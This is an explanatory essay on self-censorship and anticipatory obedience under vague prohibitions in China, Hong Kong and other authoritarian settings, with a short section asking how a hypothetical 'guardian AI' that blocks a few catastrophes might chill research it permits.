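# Self-censorship by firms and researchers under vague prohibitions in authoritarian states

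## Self-censorship, vague bans and the question of a guardian AI

Self-censorship means withholding or altering speech, publications or research to avoid punishment, without a specific order to do so. It tends to appear where a state punishes speech under a vague prohibition, one whose wording, status or application leaves people unable to tell in advance which acts it covers. Much of the research on self-censorship concerns China, and a recent case from Hong Kong shows how it develops.

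In July 2026 the Taiwan branch of Jaguar Logistics, a Hong Kong freight company, announced that it would stop carrying "illegal books" to Hong Kong and stop serving bookshops under investigation by the national security police. Because there is no official list of illegal books, a reporter posing as a customer asked the company how it decided. According to The Collective HK's *721 七年 國安查禁書* (2026), a newsletter from a Hong Kong news outlet, staff said they refused any book that was involved in a national security case, that officials had criticised by name, or that the Hong Kong Book Fair had once ordered off the shelves. EU SEE's *National Security Police raids on independent bookstores and supply-chain censorship*, an alert from a project that monitors conditions for civil society, reports the company's explanation that customs officers had earlier held whole containers, at a significant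 loss to the firm. The company now wanted book lists in advance and refused to deliver goods to the four independent shops that police had searched.

Police had arrested 11 people in connection with those four shops since March, on suspicion of offences that included selling seditious publications, which DW reports can bring up to seven years in prison. Cheng, in *Hong Kong checks ‘almost every book shipment from Taiwan’*, reported that, according to Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, customs inspections used to come once every several months but had covered nearly every order since the spring. Yet when journalists asked Hong Kong's security secretary, Chris Tang, whether the government would publish a list of banned books, he refused, saying that a list would hamper enforcement. In Michigan Public's *Hong Kong official warns booksellers on security risks after raids* (2026), Tang insists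 that the law is clear and compares a bookseller to a food seller, who has to make sure the food is not poisonous. One of the raided shops, Have A Nice Stay, said that it could not read every book and lacked the ability to judge which ones were "problematic".

Some of what Jaguar gave up was probably dangerous to carry, such as a title at the centre of a prosecution. The danger was less clear for a box of ordinary novels addressed to a shop that the police had searched, and no official is reported to have told carriers to refuse one. Jaguar also feared that customs would hold a whole container because of one suspect book, delaying everything else in it. The firm therefore had a commercial reason to stay well away from such books and from anyone likely to order them.

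Jaguar's conduct suggests that obedience to a powerful enforcer (the authority that can punish or block) can reach far beyond what the enforcer forbids. It does not show how often this happens or how far it goes, and EU SEE's description of "systemic self-censorship" across international logistics rests on this one company. People and firms also sometimes quietly do less than the authorities ask. Hong Kong is an imperfect guide to the mainland. It has its own courts and its own security ordinance on top of the law that Beijing imposed in 2020, and its reporters could still phone a freight company and publish the answer.

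### Self-censorship and its neighbours

Censorship by officials is, in principle, the easiest thing to distinguish from self-censorship. An official who blocks a publication or orders its withdrawal has censored it, and the person who obeys has not censored themselves. In a clear example from Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), the authorities in Beijing reportedly demanded in May 2026 that the Rainbow Run, a sports event organised by the Finnish embassy, be cancelled. The same statement describes a harder case, in which the Institut français, the French government's cultural organisation, cancelled two days of LGBT-themed film screenings in Beijing after visits from the police, who had apparently demanded to check the identity cards of Chinese people planning to attend. The institute censored itself if the police only asked for the cards, but not if they told it to cancel, and outsiders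 often cannot find out which happened.

Companies also censor their users. On June 17, 2026, WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app, suspended the account of a Beijing centre that supports LGBT people who have faced gender-based violence. WeChat cited a breach of regulations and gave no details. The centre had not censored itself, because it had published what it wanted to. Journalists and scholars sometimes call a company's censorship of its users self-censorship too, reasoning that the company acts to protect itself. That usage conflates two different things, how much users hold back before they post and how much a company removes afterwards.

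Ordinary tact and editorial choice are much harder to rule out, because from outside they look the same as fear. A bookshop that does not stock a political memoir may be afraid of the police, or may know that nobody will buy it. To tell which, we would need to know what the bookshop would have done if no punishment had been possible, and we can rarely observe that. Guesses about motive can be badly wrong. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), the political scientist Margaret Roberts cited surveys that put the share of urban Chinese residents who used a VPN, software that gets round the state's block on foreign websites, at only about 3 to 5 per cent. When surveyors asked people who knew they could get round the block why they did not, many answered that they had no reason to, did not know how or found it too much bother. Very few mentioned being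 afraid.

Bookshops may also close for more than one reason. Have A Nice Stay had announced its closure before the July raid, and its reasons included both money troubles and the elusive red line. Luck Win, a Hong Kong bookshop more than four decades old, said in October 2026 that it would close by the end of the year. Lingua Sinica's *Another Hong Kong Bookstore Turns the Page* (2026) notes that the shop, like others before it, did not say exactly why.

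### Doing more than the rule requires, and doing less

Over-compliance means giving up acts that the enforcer neither forbids nor would punish. Under-compliance means doing less than the enforcer has asked. The margin falls between the two, and is the distance a person or firm keeps from where the limit probably lies. Keith Richburg, then president of Hong Kong's Foreign Correspondents' Club, described a margin when he explained why the club had cancelled its Human Rights Press Awards. In Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong press club still has role to play, president says* (2022), he spoke of cases where the club would be treading "a little bit too close to a red line" that might get it shut down.

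Whether the club over-complied depends on what would have happened had it gone ahead with the awards, which nobody knows. Hong Kong Free Press' *Human Rights Press Awards axed after Stand News wins* (2022) gives reason to think the danger was real. The judges had reportedly picked Stand News, a news outlet that closed after a police raid, for four awards and five merits, and two of its former employees were facing sedition charges. The club openly cited "significant areas of uncertainty" and said it did not want to break the law by accident. But there is no reliable account of what the authorities actually forbade to serve as a baseline.

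A film release cancelled in 2023 has the reverse problem, with evidence of permission but not of motive. The distributor of *Winnie-the-Pooh: Blood and Honey*, a horror film about a character whom Chinese internet users have likened to President Xi Jinping, pulled it from Hong Kong two days before it was due to open. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Winnie the Pooh horror film pulled in Hong Kong* (2023), the city's film censor had issued a certificate of approval. The distributor gave no explanation, so the cause could have been a private warning from another official, fear without any warning, or something unrelated to politics. A convincing case of over-compliance out of fear needs evidence of both the permission and the motive, and it is unusual to have both.

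The main difficulty in measuring compliance is choosing a baseline. One option is the text of the law, but if the text is vague enough, almost any political remark falls under it, so nearly everyone seems to under-comply and over-compliance is ruled out by definition. Another option is what the authorities actually punish. *Meatspace*, Batke and Edelson's study of how China governs its internet, compares Chinese online censorship to speed limits in the United States. Drivers go a few miles an hour over the limit because they expect to get away with it, but they seldom drive at twice the limit. Chinese internet users likewise slip a joke past the censors but mostly do not post a call for rebellion. Both groups under-comply with the written rules, but their behavior is about what one would expect given what the authorities bother to enforce.

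Enforcement practice does not give a clear baseline for measuring over-compliance either. When a speed limit is set below the speed of normal traffic, police can fine someone who drives like everyone else, and whom they stop may depend on an officer's mood or pressure to write more tickets. Punishment under a vague rule is similarly a matter of probability, so "would not punish" has to mean "would be very unlikely to punish". Over-compliance is therefore not always a mistake. A publisher who faces a small chance of prison and has no way to check whether a book is safe may be sensible to drop it, even if it would have caused no trouble.

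### How China regulates online content

The Cyberspace Administration of China has been the main regulator of online content in mainland China since 2014. It writes and enforces the rules on what may appear online, and also covers data security and privacy. Its reach is uneven. Batke and Edelson cite a 2022 study by sociologists at the University of Macau, which found that local censorship offices had so little authority over the big platforms that their staff reported posts one at a time, using the same "Report" button as ordinary users. Many of these posts, such as jokes about a new mayor's clothes, would bother only a local leader.

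The Chinese government's control over websites begins with permission to operate. Anyone who wants to run a public website has to register with the government as an internet content provider. Publishing news requires a further licence, which privately owned platforms can get only to host or reprint news from approved sources, not to gather it. Users have to register under their real identities before they can post. The government can suspend or close a service it finds unsatisfactory, which matters more to a large company than most fines do.

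Platform liability is the rule that a company answers for what its users post. United States law largely shields platforms from this liability. A Chinese platform has to monitor content in real time and answers to the regulator for banned political material even if nobody has complained. Chinese regulators call this duty the platform's "primary responsibility". "Self-discipline" is a separate term for what industry associations with close ties to the government are supposed to encourage among their members, partly through public pledges. More than 100 companies signed one such pledge in 2002. Neither term means self-censorship, since a platform that carries out its duty is mostly policing other people's speech. One Chinese video-streaming service warned investors in a 2020 filing in the United States that government campaigns could bring fines, loss of its licences or closure, whatever efforts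 it made to control content.

China publishes its rules. The central text, the Cyberspace Administration's 2020 Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, contains two lists. Platforms "must not transmit" information on the illegal list and must "prevent and resist" information on the negative list. The illegal list has 11 entries. Some would be familiar in most countries, such as inciting crime or defaming other people. Others have no obvious boundary, such as harming the nation's honour and interests, or demeaning the deeds and spirit of heroes and martyrs. The negative list runs from sensational headlines and celebrity gossip to vulgar language. Both lists end with a catch-all entry for other such content. The definition of illegal information has changed little since 2000, so its vagueness is not due to the rules being new. Officials and companies rarely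 explain in advance what an entry covers. The China scholar Perry Link compared this silence to an anaconda coiled in a chandelier above the dinner guests.

Besides published law, companies and newsrooms receive directives, which are specific, usually unpublished instructions from officials to remove or promote something. For years, leaked directives gave researchers their best view of what the state wanted on a given day, but Batke and Edelson report that leaks have become rare. They also point out that even a leaked directive is evidence only of what officials demanded, not of what the company then did. Measuring over-compliance or under-compliance by platforms requires evidence of both.

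The state threatens some people more than others. Roberts divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear covers threats and punishments meant to make people censor themselves. Friction makes information slower or harder to find, for instance when companies delete posts at the government's direction, and flooding buries it under distracting material. In Roberts's account, the authorities aimed fear mainly at prominent people, such as journalists, activists, academics and users with large followings, while most of the public met only friction and flooding and often did not notice. That was in 2017, and this has probably changed. Batke and Edelson cite a 2021 study of published punishments, which concluded that the targets had widened to almost anyone who challenges official narratives. In 2024 police began questioning people merely for following a particular account on X,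 though most people who break the rules are still never punished.

Unlike platforms, most mainland universities are public institutions led by a Communist Party committee, so the state that a scholar might offend is also, in effect, the scholar's employer. Roberts notes that for people in such positions the censor is often an editor or a boss. A foreign scholar has no Chinese employer to fear, but may need a visa or access to an archive, and may have colleagues and interviewees within reach of the police. The limits can therefore affect academics who never enter the country. Schimmel (2026), in *Holding a law conference in Hong Kong risks delegates’ safety*, argued that scholars whose work might lead them to raise topics forbidden by Beijing would have to skip a law conference planned for Hong Kong in 2027. This is a critic's forecast, and if it comes true, the scholars who stay away will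 not learn whether they would have got into trouble by attending.

### The guardian AI

A guardian AI is a hypothetical, very powerful AI that prevents a short list of catastrophes, such as the release of an engineered plague, and otherwise leaves people to run their affairs. Writers on AI safety have proposed several versions. The idea appeals largely because the list is short, so people would lose only the freedom to do a few terrible things. But if laboratories and companies kept a wide margin around each forbidden act, they might also drop research or products that the AI would never have blocked. The list would not show that loss, so people who discuss a guardian AI also ask how it would affect the science and business it permits.

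## How a prohibition stays vague, and how people learn its limits

A rule can be unclear in several ways, and writing it more precisely fixes only one of them. *Citizenship in the shadow of law* (Frost and Schaaf, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of legal ambiguity: unclear wording, unclear legal status, contradictory rules and unclear enforcement. It draws on interviews with 210 people in Jordan, from cabinet ministers to ordinary residents. In July 1988, during a Palestinian uprising in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, King Hussein announced that Jordan was cutting its legal ties with the territory. Government regulations then reclassified the people living there as Palestinian, and about a million of them lost their Jordanian nationality overnight. Officials have continued to revoke people's nationality, sometimes when a parent comes in to register a child for school. China and Hong Kong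 also have all four kinds of ambiguity.

When most people call a law vague, they mean that its wording is unclear. A Chinese draft law of 2006 would have let the government fine news outlets for reporting disasters and accidents in a way that caused "serious consequences". *Pressing Back* (Hassid 2010), a study of Chinese journalists, points out that the draft's definition of "serious" ranged from "especially significant" to "ordinary". Hong Kong's 2024 security ordinance covers state secrets about "economic or social development", among other things. The political scientist Stephan Ortmann observes in an article carried by Domino Theory that this could in theory include some ordinary scholarship. The ordinance tries to narrow the offence, but a court would decide how serious a disclosure was only after it had been made.

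Sometimes people can read a rule but cannot tell whether it is law. Jordanians still argue about whether the king's speech and the regulations based on it count as law. Because no statute governed those regulations, the power to revoke nationality gradually passed from the king and cabinet to ordinary police officers. The problem is milder in Hong Kong. Its sedition law refers to acts that incite "disaffection" towards the government, a broad term, but one that appears in the statute. Officials also warn against "soft resistance", a political phrase, and scholars have to guess whether conduct officials describe this way will count as a crime.

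Rules can also contradict each other. Article 137 of Hong Kong's Basic Law, the city's de facto constitution, allows educational institutions to "enjoy academic freedom". The National Security Law that Beijing imposed in June 2020 sets penalties of up to life in prison for the loosely defined crimes of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. A lecturer planning a course on independence movements cannot tell from the two texts which a judge would put first. In Jordan, a 1954 law still guarantees the nationality that the 1988 regulations took away, and judges in effect choose between them case by case. One former minister put revocations at about 1,600 to 1,700 a year, but in most years fewer than 20 people go to court over a revocation.

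Article 38 of the National Security Law is quite clear by comparison. It covers offences committed outside Hong Kong, even by "a person who is not a permanent resident of the region", but nobody abroad can work out whether the police would ever use it. A foreign law professor who has called for sanctions on Hong Kong officials would need to know this before attending the 2027 conference that Schimmel warned about. The government has since made enforcement harder to predict. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (2026), in June 2026 the government gave the city's leader the power to designate any criminal act a national security case, which can deprive the accused of the right to bail.

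Hong Kong's security secretary refused to provide a list of banned books. Such a list would clarify only the wording of the prohibition. Booksellers would still not know how often the police would enforce it, or whether they would also act against unlisted books.

### Link's argument that vagueness is purposeful

In 2001 the Chinese authorities arrested two sociologists who lived abroad, Gao Zhan and Li Shaomin, during research trips to China. They accused both of spying by collecting "internal" documents. Many other scholars collected such documents without trouble, and some were on sale in bookshops. Perry Link, then a professor at Princeton, argued in *The Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2002) that the authorities deliberately leave it unclear why they arrest some people and not others, because a vague accusation has four advantages for them.

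A vague accusation frightens more people than a specific one. A Chinese scholar in the United States who does not know why the police arrested Gao has to consider that the reason might be something they also do. If the police had explained the arrest, most of Gao's colleagues could have concluded that their own work was safe, or found out how to make it safe. A vague accusation also leads each person to give up more. During the campaign against "spiritual pollution" in the 1980s, the authorities punished some people for having long hair but not others whose hair was just as long. Everybody understood that spiritual pollution was bad but not what it consisted of, so the prudent course was to be careful about everything.

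The other two advantages have little to do with self-censorship. Vagueness can help interrogators, because a detainee who has to guess at the charge may confess to things the police did not know, about himself or someone else. When Li asked why he was under arrest, his captors answered, "You yourself know the reason." Vagueness also lets officials pick their targets. If a rule forbids something that many people do, an official can arrest any of them for an undisclosed reason and still point to a law. Officials who valued vagueness for either purpose would want to keep it even if it made nobody more cautious.

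Link contrasted this with the Soviet Union, where censors issued handbooks of forbidden phrases and a large bureaucracy enforced them. In China, writers and editors had to judge the risk for themselves. The anaconda in his title stands for the Chinese state, which rarely has to act because people adjust their own behavior. One young professor cancelled a research trip in 2001 although she worked on the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. She did not think the topic was dangerous, but she had no idea what was, and wondered whether it might be her friends or her itinerary.

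The essay makes a strong case that vagueness is useful to the Chinese state. It is weaker on whether anyone chose to be vague, since a government can benefit from bad drafting it never planned. Link's best evidence of choice is that officials could be precise when they wanted something specific. Several Americans who had helped publish *The Tiananmen Papers*, a collection of internal documents on the 1989 massacre, could no longer get visas. One of them asked why and received a letter from an official suggesting that "certain apologies" for the book might resolve the problem. This is only one letter, but it suggests that when officials are vague in other cases, it isn't because they are unable to be clear.

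### Design or accident

Hassid looked for more direct evidence. A former newspaper editor told him that a high-level official had opposed a national press law "because then they [journalists] would know everything". In 2007 regulators announced that each print outlet would get 12 points and could face closure if it lost them all, but they did not disclose how many points an outlet would lose for an offence. A political scientist who worked on surveys in China said in a 2009 talk that his Chinese colleagues were not allowed to know in advance which questions would be acceptable.

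Hassid also compared China with Taiwan, which had an authoritarian government until the 1980s. In its later years that government controlled the press through fairly explicit legal procedures, and publishers learned to exploit them. One obtained three licences so that whenever the authorities suspended one magazine he could keep publishing under another. Taiwan shows that an authoritarian government in a similar culture could write clearer rules. It is less certain that these rules made the press bolder, because the government was also beginning to relax its control.

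Hassid called much of this evidence circumstantial. He knew of no detailed study of how the Communist Party's propaganda department works from day to day, he got the official's remark second-hand, and reporters may not have known the details of the points system. Vague rules also have at least three other explanations.

One reason prohibitions stay vague is that several agencies enforce them. Chinese news outlets answer to the propaganda department, state regulators and the local branches of both, and outsiders know little about how these bodies divide their powers. If one office tolerates an article that another would punish, the limit is unclear to editors even though nobody intended it to be.

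Local officials may also punish people to protect themselves. In 2003 the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a newspaper in Guangzhou, reported the death of Sun Zhigang, a designer whom police had detained for not carrying his temporary residence permit. Staff at the detention centre had beaten him to death. Newspapers across China reprinted the story, and the government repealed the law that authorised such centres. A few months later police raided the newspaper and detained its top editor and six other officials. Two of the newspaper's staff went to prison for corruption, on weak evidence. Many journalists believed that local officials were taking revenge. A reporter at a sister newspaper told Hassid that the order had come from the top of the provincial government, but Hassid could not establish what part Beijing had played. If the reporter was right, journalists across the country may have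 learned to fear a limit that the central government never set.

The third explanation is that lawmakers use broad words because they cannot foresee every case, especially in an emergency. Jordan fits this quite well, since King Hussein was in a hurry in 1988, wanted to be able to reverse his decision later, and could not rely on a parliament in which the West Bank held half the seats. Hong Kong's security law also followed a crisis, the mass protests of 2019. However, Frost and Schaaf found that Jordan's rules stayed unclear partly because interior ministers, bureaucrats and security agencies came to like the discretion and wanted to keep it.

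Vagueness also has a disadvantage for rulers because it gives power to their subordinates, which is a reason to doubt that rulers always want it. A former Jordanian minister, explaining why the king did not stop his own officials from misusing the regulations, said that the king could not fight 100 wars at the same time. Some authoritarian governments prefer clear and brutal laws to avoid this problem.

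Drafting records would be the best evidence of whether a prohibition is vague by design, but governments seldom release them. Without them, researchers can look at what officials do once they could easily clarify the rule. If officials only wanted room for unforeseen cases, researchers should see them fill in the gaps as cases arise and answer people who ask. If competition between agencies kept the rule vague, its limits should become clearer once one agency takes charge. If officials want people to guess, researchers should see them refuse requests for guidance and keep quiet about the reasons for punishments.

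China's definition of illegal online information has stayed vague even though one agency has led internet regulation for more than a decade. Hong Kong's security secretary refused to list banned books. He may have wanted booksellers to guess, or he may have worried that publishers would evade the list. These cases make it more likely that officials deliberately keep some rules vague, but there is less evidence that they intended the vagueness when they wrote the rules.

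### What restrains everyone else

Whatever the reason for a vague rule, people still have to work out what it means for them. In *Amplifying Silence*, Stern and Hassid (2012) ask what keeps Chinese journalists and lawyers in line when administrative punishment, imprisonment and violence affect far fewer than 1 per cent of them. By Hassid's figures, about 30 of more than 173,000 registered journalists were in prison in 2009, or roughly one in 5,800.

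Some self-censorship has causes other than vague rules. A large share of many reporters' pay depends on how many of their articles are published, so a reporter whose editors keep rejecting articles soon runs short of money. The Party can also appoint and remove the top editors of most newspapers. In *The Good Lawyer*, Stern and Liu (2020) describe a gentler influence on lawyers, in which the state shapes the profession's idea of what a good lawyer does.

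People can also find out what officials want. Editors receive directives to avoid specific topics, and some subjects, such as independence for Taiwan, are so obviously off limits that no directive is needed. Editors with friends in senior positions hear about policy changes early. Hassid argues that these editors gain influence in a newsroom because they can reduce their colleagues' uncertainty, and that they are often the people the Party trusts most.

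That leaves many stories that nobody has either banned or approved. In these cases, journalists and lawyers rely heavily on what they have heard about others who got into trouble. Stern and Hassid call these accounts control parables, "stories about transgression that counsel caution and restrict political possibilities".

The arrests at the *Southern Metropolis Daily* show how such a story can form. Officials attributed the arrests to corruption, but many journalists did not believe this. When colleagues cannot explain a punishment, they look for a cause themselves, usually in something the victim did recently. The newspaper had exposed Sun's death and reported that officials were covering up the SARS epidemic. Whoever tells the story has to settle on a cause, and often blames the victim for going too far. After passing through a few newsrooms, the story becomes advice, perhaps to avoid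 reporting on the police or never to embarrass the same officials twice. A reporter with a similar article then drops it. No official has confirmed the supposed cause, and since the article never appears, nobody finds out whether it would have been safe.

In Stern and Hassid's account, colleagues often tell these parables and offer speculative explanations, so officials did not have to invent them. A puzzling new regulation can prompt a parable, and so can an arrest. The stories can also encourage people by helping them see which risks are worth taking. They are hard to count because they seldom appear online, where few people want to discuss a crackdown that the government is likely to see them discussing.

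When people hear that someone was punished but not why, more of them have reason to worry than if a published ruling had named the offence, because they cannot tell which details matter. Suppose a scholar who lost her job had done five unusual things, such as accepting a foreign grant and interviewing a former protester. Suppose also that 10 per cent of her colleagues had done any given one of these things, independently of the others. If a tribunal announces that the grant was the offence, the 10 per cent with such grants have reason to worry. If nobody gives a reason, everyone who has done at least one of the five things has reason to worry, which is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent of her colleagues.

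Those people each have less reason to worry, though, because any one of the five things has only a one-in-five chance of being the cause. Most would probably carry on if the penalty were a small fine, but if it were prison or the end of a career, a one-in-five chance might be enough to stop them. An unexplained punishment therefore warns more people, but each less strongly, and whether it deters more in total depends largely on how severe it is.

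A published ruling shows people more precisely what is forbidden only if the judges' reasoning is narrow. Poon (2026), in *Opinion*, complains that Hong Kong's offence of "collusion with foreign forces" is so broad that the judge effectively decides what it covers. The activist Joshua Wong pleaded guilty to it in September 2026, so there was no contested trial to help other people learn where lobbying foreign politicians ends and collusion begins.

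### Hong Kong's universities since 2020

Some academics in Hong Kong became more cautious before there were any cautionary stories to learn from. Power, Lam and Cheung found in *National security law* that the city's scholars were divided in 2020, with some predicting the end of academic freedom and others warning against alarmism. The American Political Science Association moved a workshop on protest from Hong Kong to Seoul. One academic later recalled a colleague who deleted all his articles from a local news site after the national security law passed, when nobody knew how the authorities would use it.

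Police arrested at least 100 people under Hong Kong's 2020 national security law in its first six months, and at least 24 of those arrests involved charges over speech, according to *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022). By the end of 2025, there had been 385 arrests and at least 174 convictions for all national security offences, according to government figures in EU SEE's *Enabling Environment Snapshot Hong Kong* (2026). That is a tiny fraction of the city's more than seven million people, but most of those arrested were activists, journalists and opposition figures, so people in those groups faced a much higher risk than the average resident. Ortmann, writing after the 2024 ordinance took effect, said that the authorities had not yet targeted any social scientist for research under the 2020 law.

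Academics in Hong Kong saw colleagues lose visas and jobs. Human Rights Watch's *We Can't Write the Truth Anymore* (2024) draws on interviews with 25 academics and 8 students from all eight of the city's publicly funded universities, conducted between October 2022 and June 2024. Trouble often started with an attack in *Wen Wei Po* or *Ta Kung Pao*, two newspapers that Beijing controls. In February 2022 they accused Brian Fong, a Hong Kong studies scholar, of spreading pro-independence ideas. Four days later his university took his research database offline and said that he no longer worked there. In February 2023 *Wen Wei Po* urged the Chinese University of Hong Kong to get rid of Rowena He, a historian of the Tiananmen massacre. That October the immigration department did not renew her visa, and the university dismissed her at once.

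One academic said that after such attacks he asked himself, "would I be next?", and that people who stay put up a barrier in their heads because they do not want to be next. Another criticised a colleague who had spoken to a prominent foreign news outlet and then failed to get a visa extension, implying that the colleague should have kept quiet. This story is close to a typical control parable, with a cause, a culprit and a moral, although the interview may have had nothing to do with the visa.

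It is hard to tell whether a rejection is political because universities also turn people down for ordinary reasons. One academic estimated that about 40 per cent of research grant applications succeed, so the rejection of a proposal to study Hong Kongers who had moved to Britain proves little. When Lingnan University dropped Law Wing-sang, a scholar active in the democracy movement, another academic pointed out that departments also cancel classes because too few students enrol. A Lingnan vice-president later revealed that the university had restructured the department to remove its scholar-activists, but most people who lose a post never get that kind of confirmation.

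Most interviewees said they regularly censored themselves on Hong Kong and Chinese politics. A student gave up a thesis topic related to the 2019 protests after an adviser called it too dangerous. A researcher made previously public data on China and Hong Kong private. Another academic doubted that anyone in Hong Kong would now apply for a grant to study the Tiananmen massacre, in which case funders never have to refuse such an application. Reassurance did not always help. When a lecturer asked whether a student could write about the former Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping, an administrator in her department said the topic was not sensitive and told her to go ahead, but she decided she was not comfortable with it.

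Some of the losses came from censorship by others rather than self-censorship. A journal edited at a Hong Kong university was about to publish one scholar's article when the editor pulled it. The head of the school later said that Beijing's liaison office in the city had been sending messages every day. The scholar eventually published the article in another language.

Human Rights Watch's interviews show that self-censorship was uneven. A small number of academics, including physical scientists, established scholars and holders of passports from major democracies, felt little or no pressure. The interviews cannot show how common self-censorship is across the universities, because Human Rights Watch campaigns against the security laws and spoke to a small number of people who were willing to risk speaking. Ortmann wrote that he taught Hong Kong politics just as he had before 2020, and that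 nobody had told him what to write.

More than 360 scholars left eight Hong Kong universities in 2021–22, according to BBC's *Hong Kong's universities shrivel in Beijing's grip*. The turnover rate was 7.4 per cent, the highest since 1997. Human Rights Watch puts the rate at 7.6 per cent for the following year and less than 6 per cent before 2021. The rise is consistent with growing fear of the law, but the pandemic disrupted academic careers in the same years, and one tenured academic who left because of the law said colleagues' reasons for leaving were not always political.

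Uncertainty also leaves people some room to work on sensitive topics. In an interview for Hong Kong Free Press' *Finding the space to speak* (2023), the journalism scholar Francis Lee, who has talked to many Hong Kong reporters about how they handle legal risk, insists that managing a risk is different from avoiding it. On the mainland, Hassid found that a few determined reporters investigated local corruption because no one had clearly forbidden it. Some mainland legal scholars even write about topics that the authorities have banned from university discussion by treating them as legal history, as *Ideology and Historiographic License in Chinese Legal Scholarship* describes.

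People who manage risk in this way need to know what has happened to others, which is getting harder to find out in Hong Kong. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2026 that police have increasingly stopped disclosing national security arrests. An academic who hears of an arrest may have to rely on rumour about who was arrested, and may know even less about why.

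## Obeying in advance: fear, ambition and agreement

People who live under a vague rule have to guess what the authorities want. Some act on that guess out of fear, and others because they hope for a promotion, are used to going along, or agree with the authorities. Anticipatory obedience means acting on such a guess before the authorities ask, whatever the motive.

Anticipatory obedience means acting on a belief about what an enforcer wants when the enforcer has not asked for that particular act. The belief may be wrong, but it has to affect what the person does. A historian who never planned to write about Tibet is not obeying anyone by leaving it alone. A general law against sedition does not count as asking, but an order to withdraw a named book does. Self-censorship, which comes from fear, is one kind of anticipatory obedience. The term also covers doing extra things that nobody has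 requested.

Other writers use similar terms more narrowly. The sociologist Kimberly Hoang, whose work Ronkin describes for Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre, uses "anticipatory compliance" to describe business and political elites who side with whoever is in power purely out of fear, since any of them could face selective corruption charges.

### Ambition and agreement in Nazi Germany

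The first lesson in the historian Timothy Snyder's *On Tyranny* (2017) is "Do not obey in advance." Snyder argued that authoritarian governments get most of their power from people who anticipate what a more repressive government will want and offer it. After Austria's chancellor gave in to Hitler's threats in early 1938, local Nazis seized Jews and made them scrub symbols of independent Austria off the streets. People who were not Nazis watched with amusement and joined in stealing Jewish property. In Snyder's view, this showed the Nazi leadership what was possible, and German Nazis followed the Austrian example that November with the Kristallnacht pogrom.

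Snyder mainly argues about the consequences of obeying in advance. Rulers who are unsure how far they can go learn from what people volunteer, and may then demand more, whatever people's motives were. He is less clear about why people obey in advance. He calls the power they hand over "freely given", which is an odd description if they are afraid, and the Austrians who robbed their neighbours presumably wanted the property. He also cites Stanley Milgram's 1961 experiment at Yale, in which most subjects followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. The experiment is therefore evidence about obeying instructions rather than anticipating them.

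Ian Kershaw, a historian of Nazi Germany, put more weight on ambition. The title of his paper *Working Towards the Führer* (1993) comes from a speech that Werner Willikens, a Nazi state secretary, gave to agriculture officials in February 1934 (*Hopping in His Matchbox*, London Review of Books). Willikens told them that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended to do, so everyone had a duty to "work towards" him along the lines he would wish. He said that anyone who made mistakes would notice soon enough, but those who got it right could one day expect "the sudden legal confirmation of [their] work".

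Kershaw used this to explain why Nazi policy kept getting more extreme although Hitler took little part in day-to-day government. He disliked reading files, stopped chairing formal committees after the first few years, and gave cryptic instructions, usually by word of mouth. But everyone knew his broad aims. Officials who wanted power or prestige competed to turn those aims into policy, and could usually count on his approval unless a proposal was inconvenient. In the parts of Poland that Germany annexed, Hitler asked only that his regional party chiefs be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, began competing in brutality to be the first to report this. Kershaw notes that this competition was allegedly the opposite of what Hitler wanted.

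In May 1942 Greiser recommended killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Others objected that the killings would be hard to keep secret and thought they should consult Hitler. Greiser replied that he saw no need to ask again, because Hitler had already told him to use his own judgement about the Jews. A frightened official would probably have wanted an answer, since permission would have protected him, but an ambitious one has a reason not to ask, because the answer might be no. Greiser did more than his leader had requested, but he gave nothing up, so "over-compliance" is the wrong word for what he did.

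Some people acted more out of agreement with the regime than out of fear or ambition. Weeks before Hitler came to power, the German Doctors' Association had proposed a law that would allow sterilisation, but only with the patient's consent. The new government's law of July 1933 dropped the consent requirement, and Kershaw describes supporters of eugenics who suddenly found they could put long-held ideas into practice.

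Kershaw also applied the phrase to people who advanced Hitler's aims indirectly. A businessman might ruin a competitor by casting doubt on his "Aryan" descent, and many people settled scores by denouncing neighbours to the Gestapo. The definition of anticipatory obedience includes them, somewhat awkwardly, because they acted on a belief about what the regime wanted, even if they cared only about hurting someone. It excludes a scientist who took a job for the research budget and happened to help the war effort.

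### Habit and hidden opinions

In *The Power of the Powerless*, the Czech playwright and later president Václav Havel (1979) described a much duller kind of obedience. He imagined a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who displays the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" among his onions and carrots. The greengrocer has never thought much about the slogan. He puts it up because he has done so for years, because everyone does, and because refusing could cause trouble. If he stopped conforming, he would lose his post as manager and some of his pay, and his children might not get into university.

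Havel thought the slogan also helped the greengrocer hide his fear from himself. The greengrocer would be ashamed of a sign that read "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", but he could tell himself that there was nothing wrong with workers uniting. If Havel was right, a researcher who asked the greengrocer about his motives might get a sincere but mistaken answer.

The people who would punish Havel's greengrocer for rebelling are a better example of anticipatory obedience than the greengrocer himself. His employer sent him the poster along with the vegetables, which is close to asking him to display it. Havel expected most of those punishing him to act without conviction, some because others expected it of them and some to prove their own loyalty. Some might well start punishing him before anyone told them to.

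Self-censorship that begins as fear can become a habit. In a 2025 interview with The Wire China, Perry Link, who wrote the essay about the anaconda, compared people in China to a hiker who comes across a huge boulder, walks round it and keeps going. Link calls this condition "fossilized fear", according to Kinkley's (2025) review of his collected essays. People in this state might keep avoiding a subject after it had become safe, because they no longer think about the danger.

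The economist Timur Kuran studied people who know quite well that they are pretending. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called it preference falsification when someone expresses a public preference that differs from their private one, which is the position they would take in a secret ballot. In his model each person publicly backs either the government or the opposition. Their private view, x, runs from 0 for the government's position to 1 for the opposition's. They compare two totals:

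- Backing the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- Backing the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

S is the share of public support a person expects the opposition to have. The functions f and F give the reputational benefit of backing each side, which grows with that side's support. N is the value of being honest, which grows as the person's public position gets closer to their private one.

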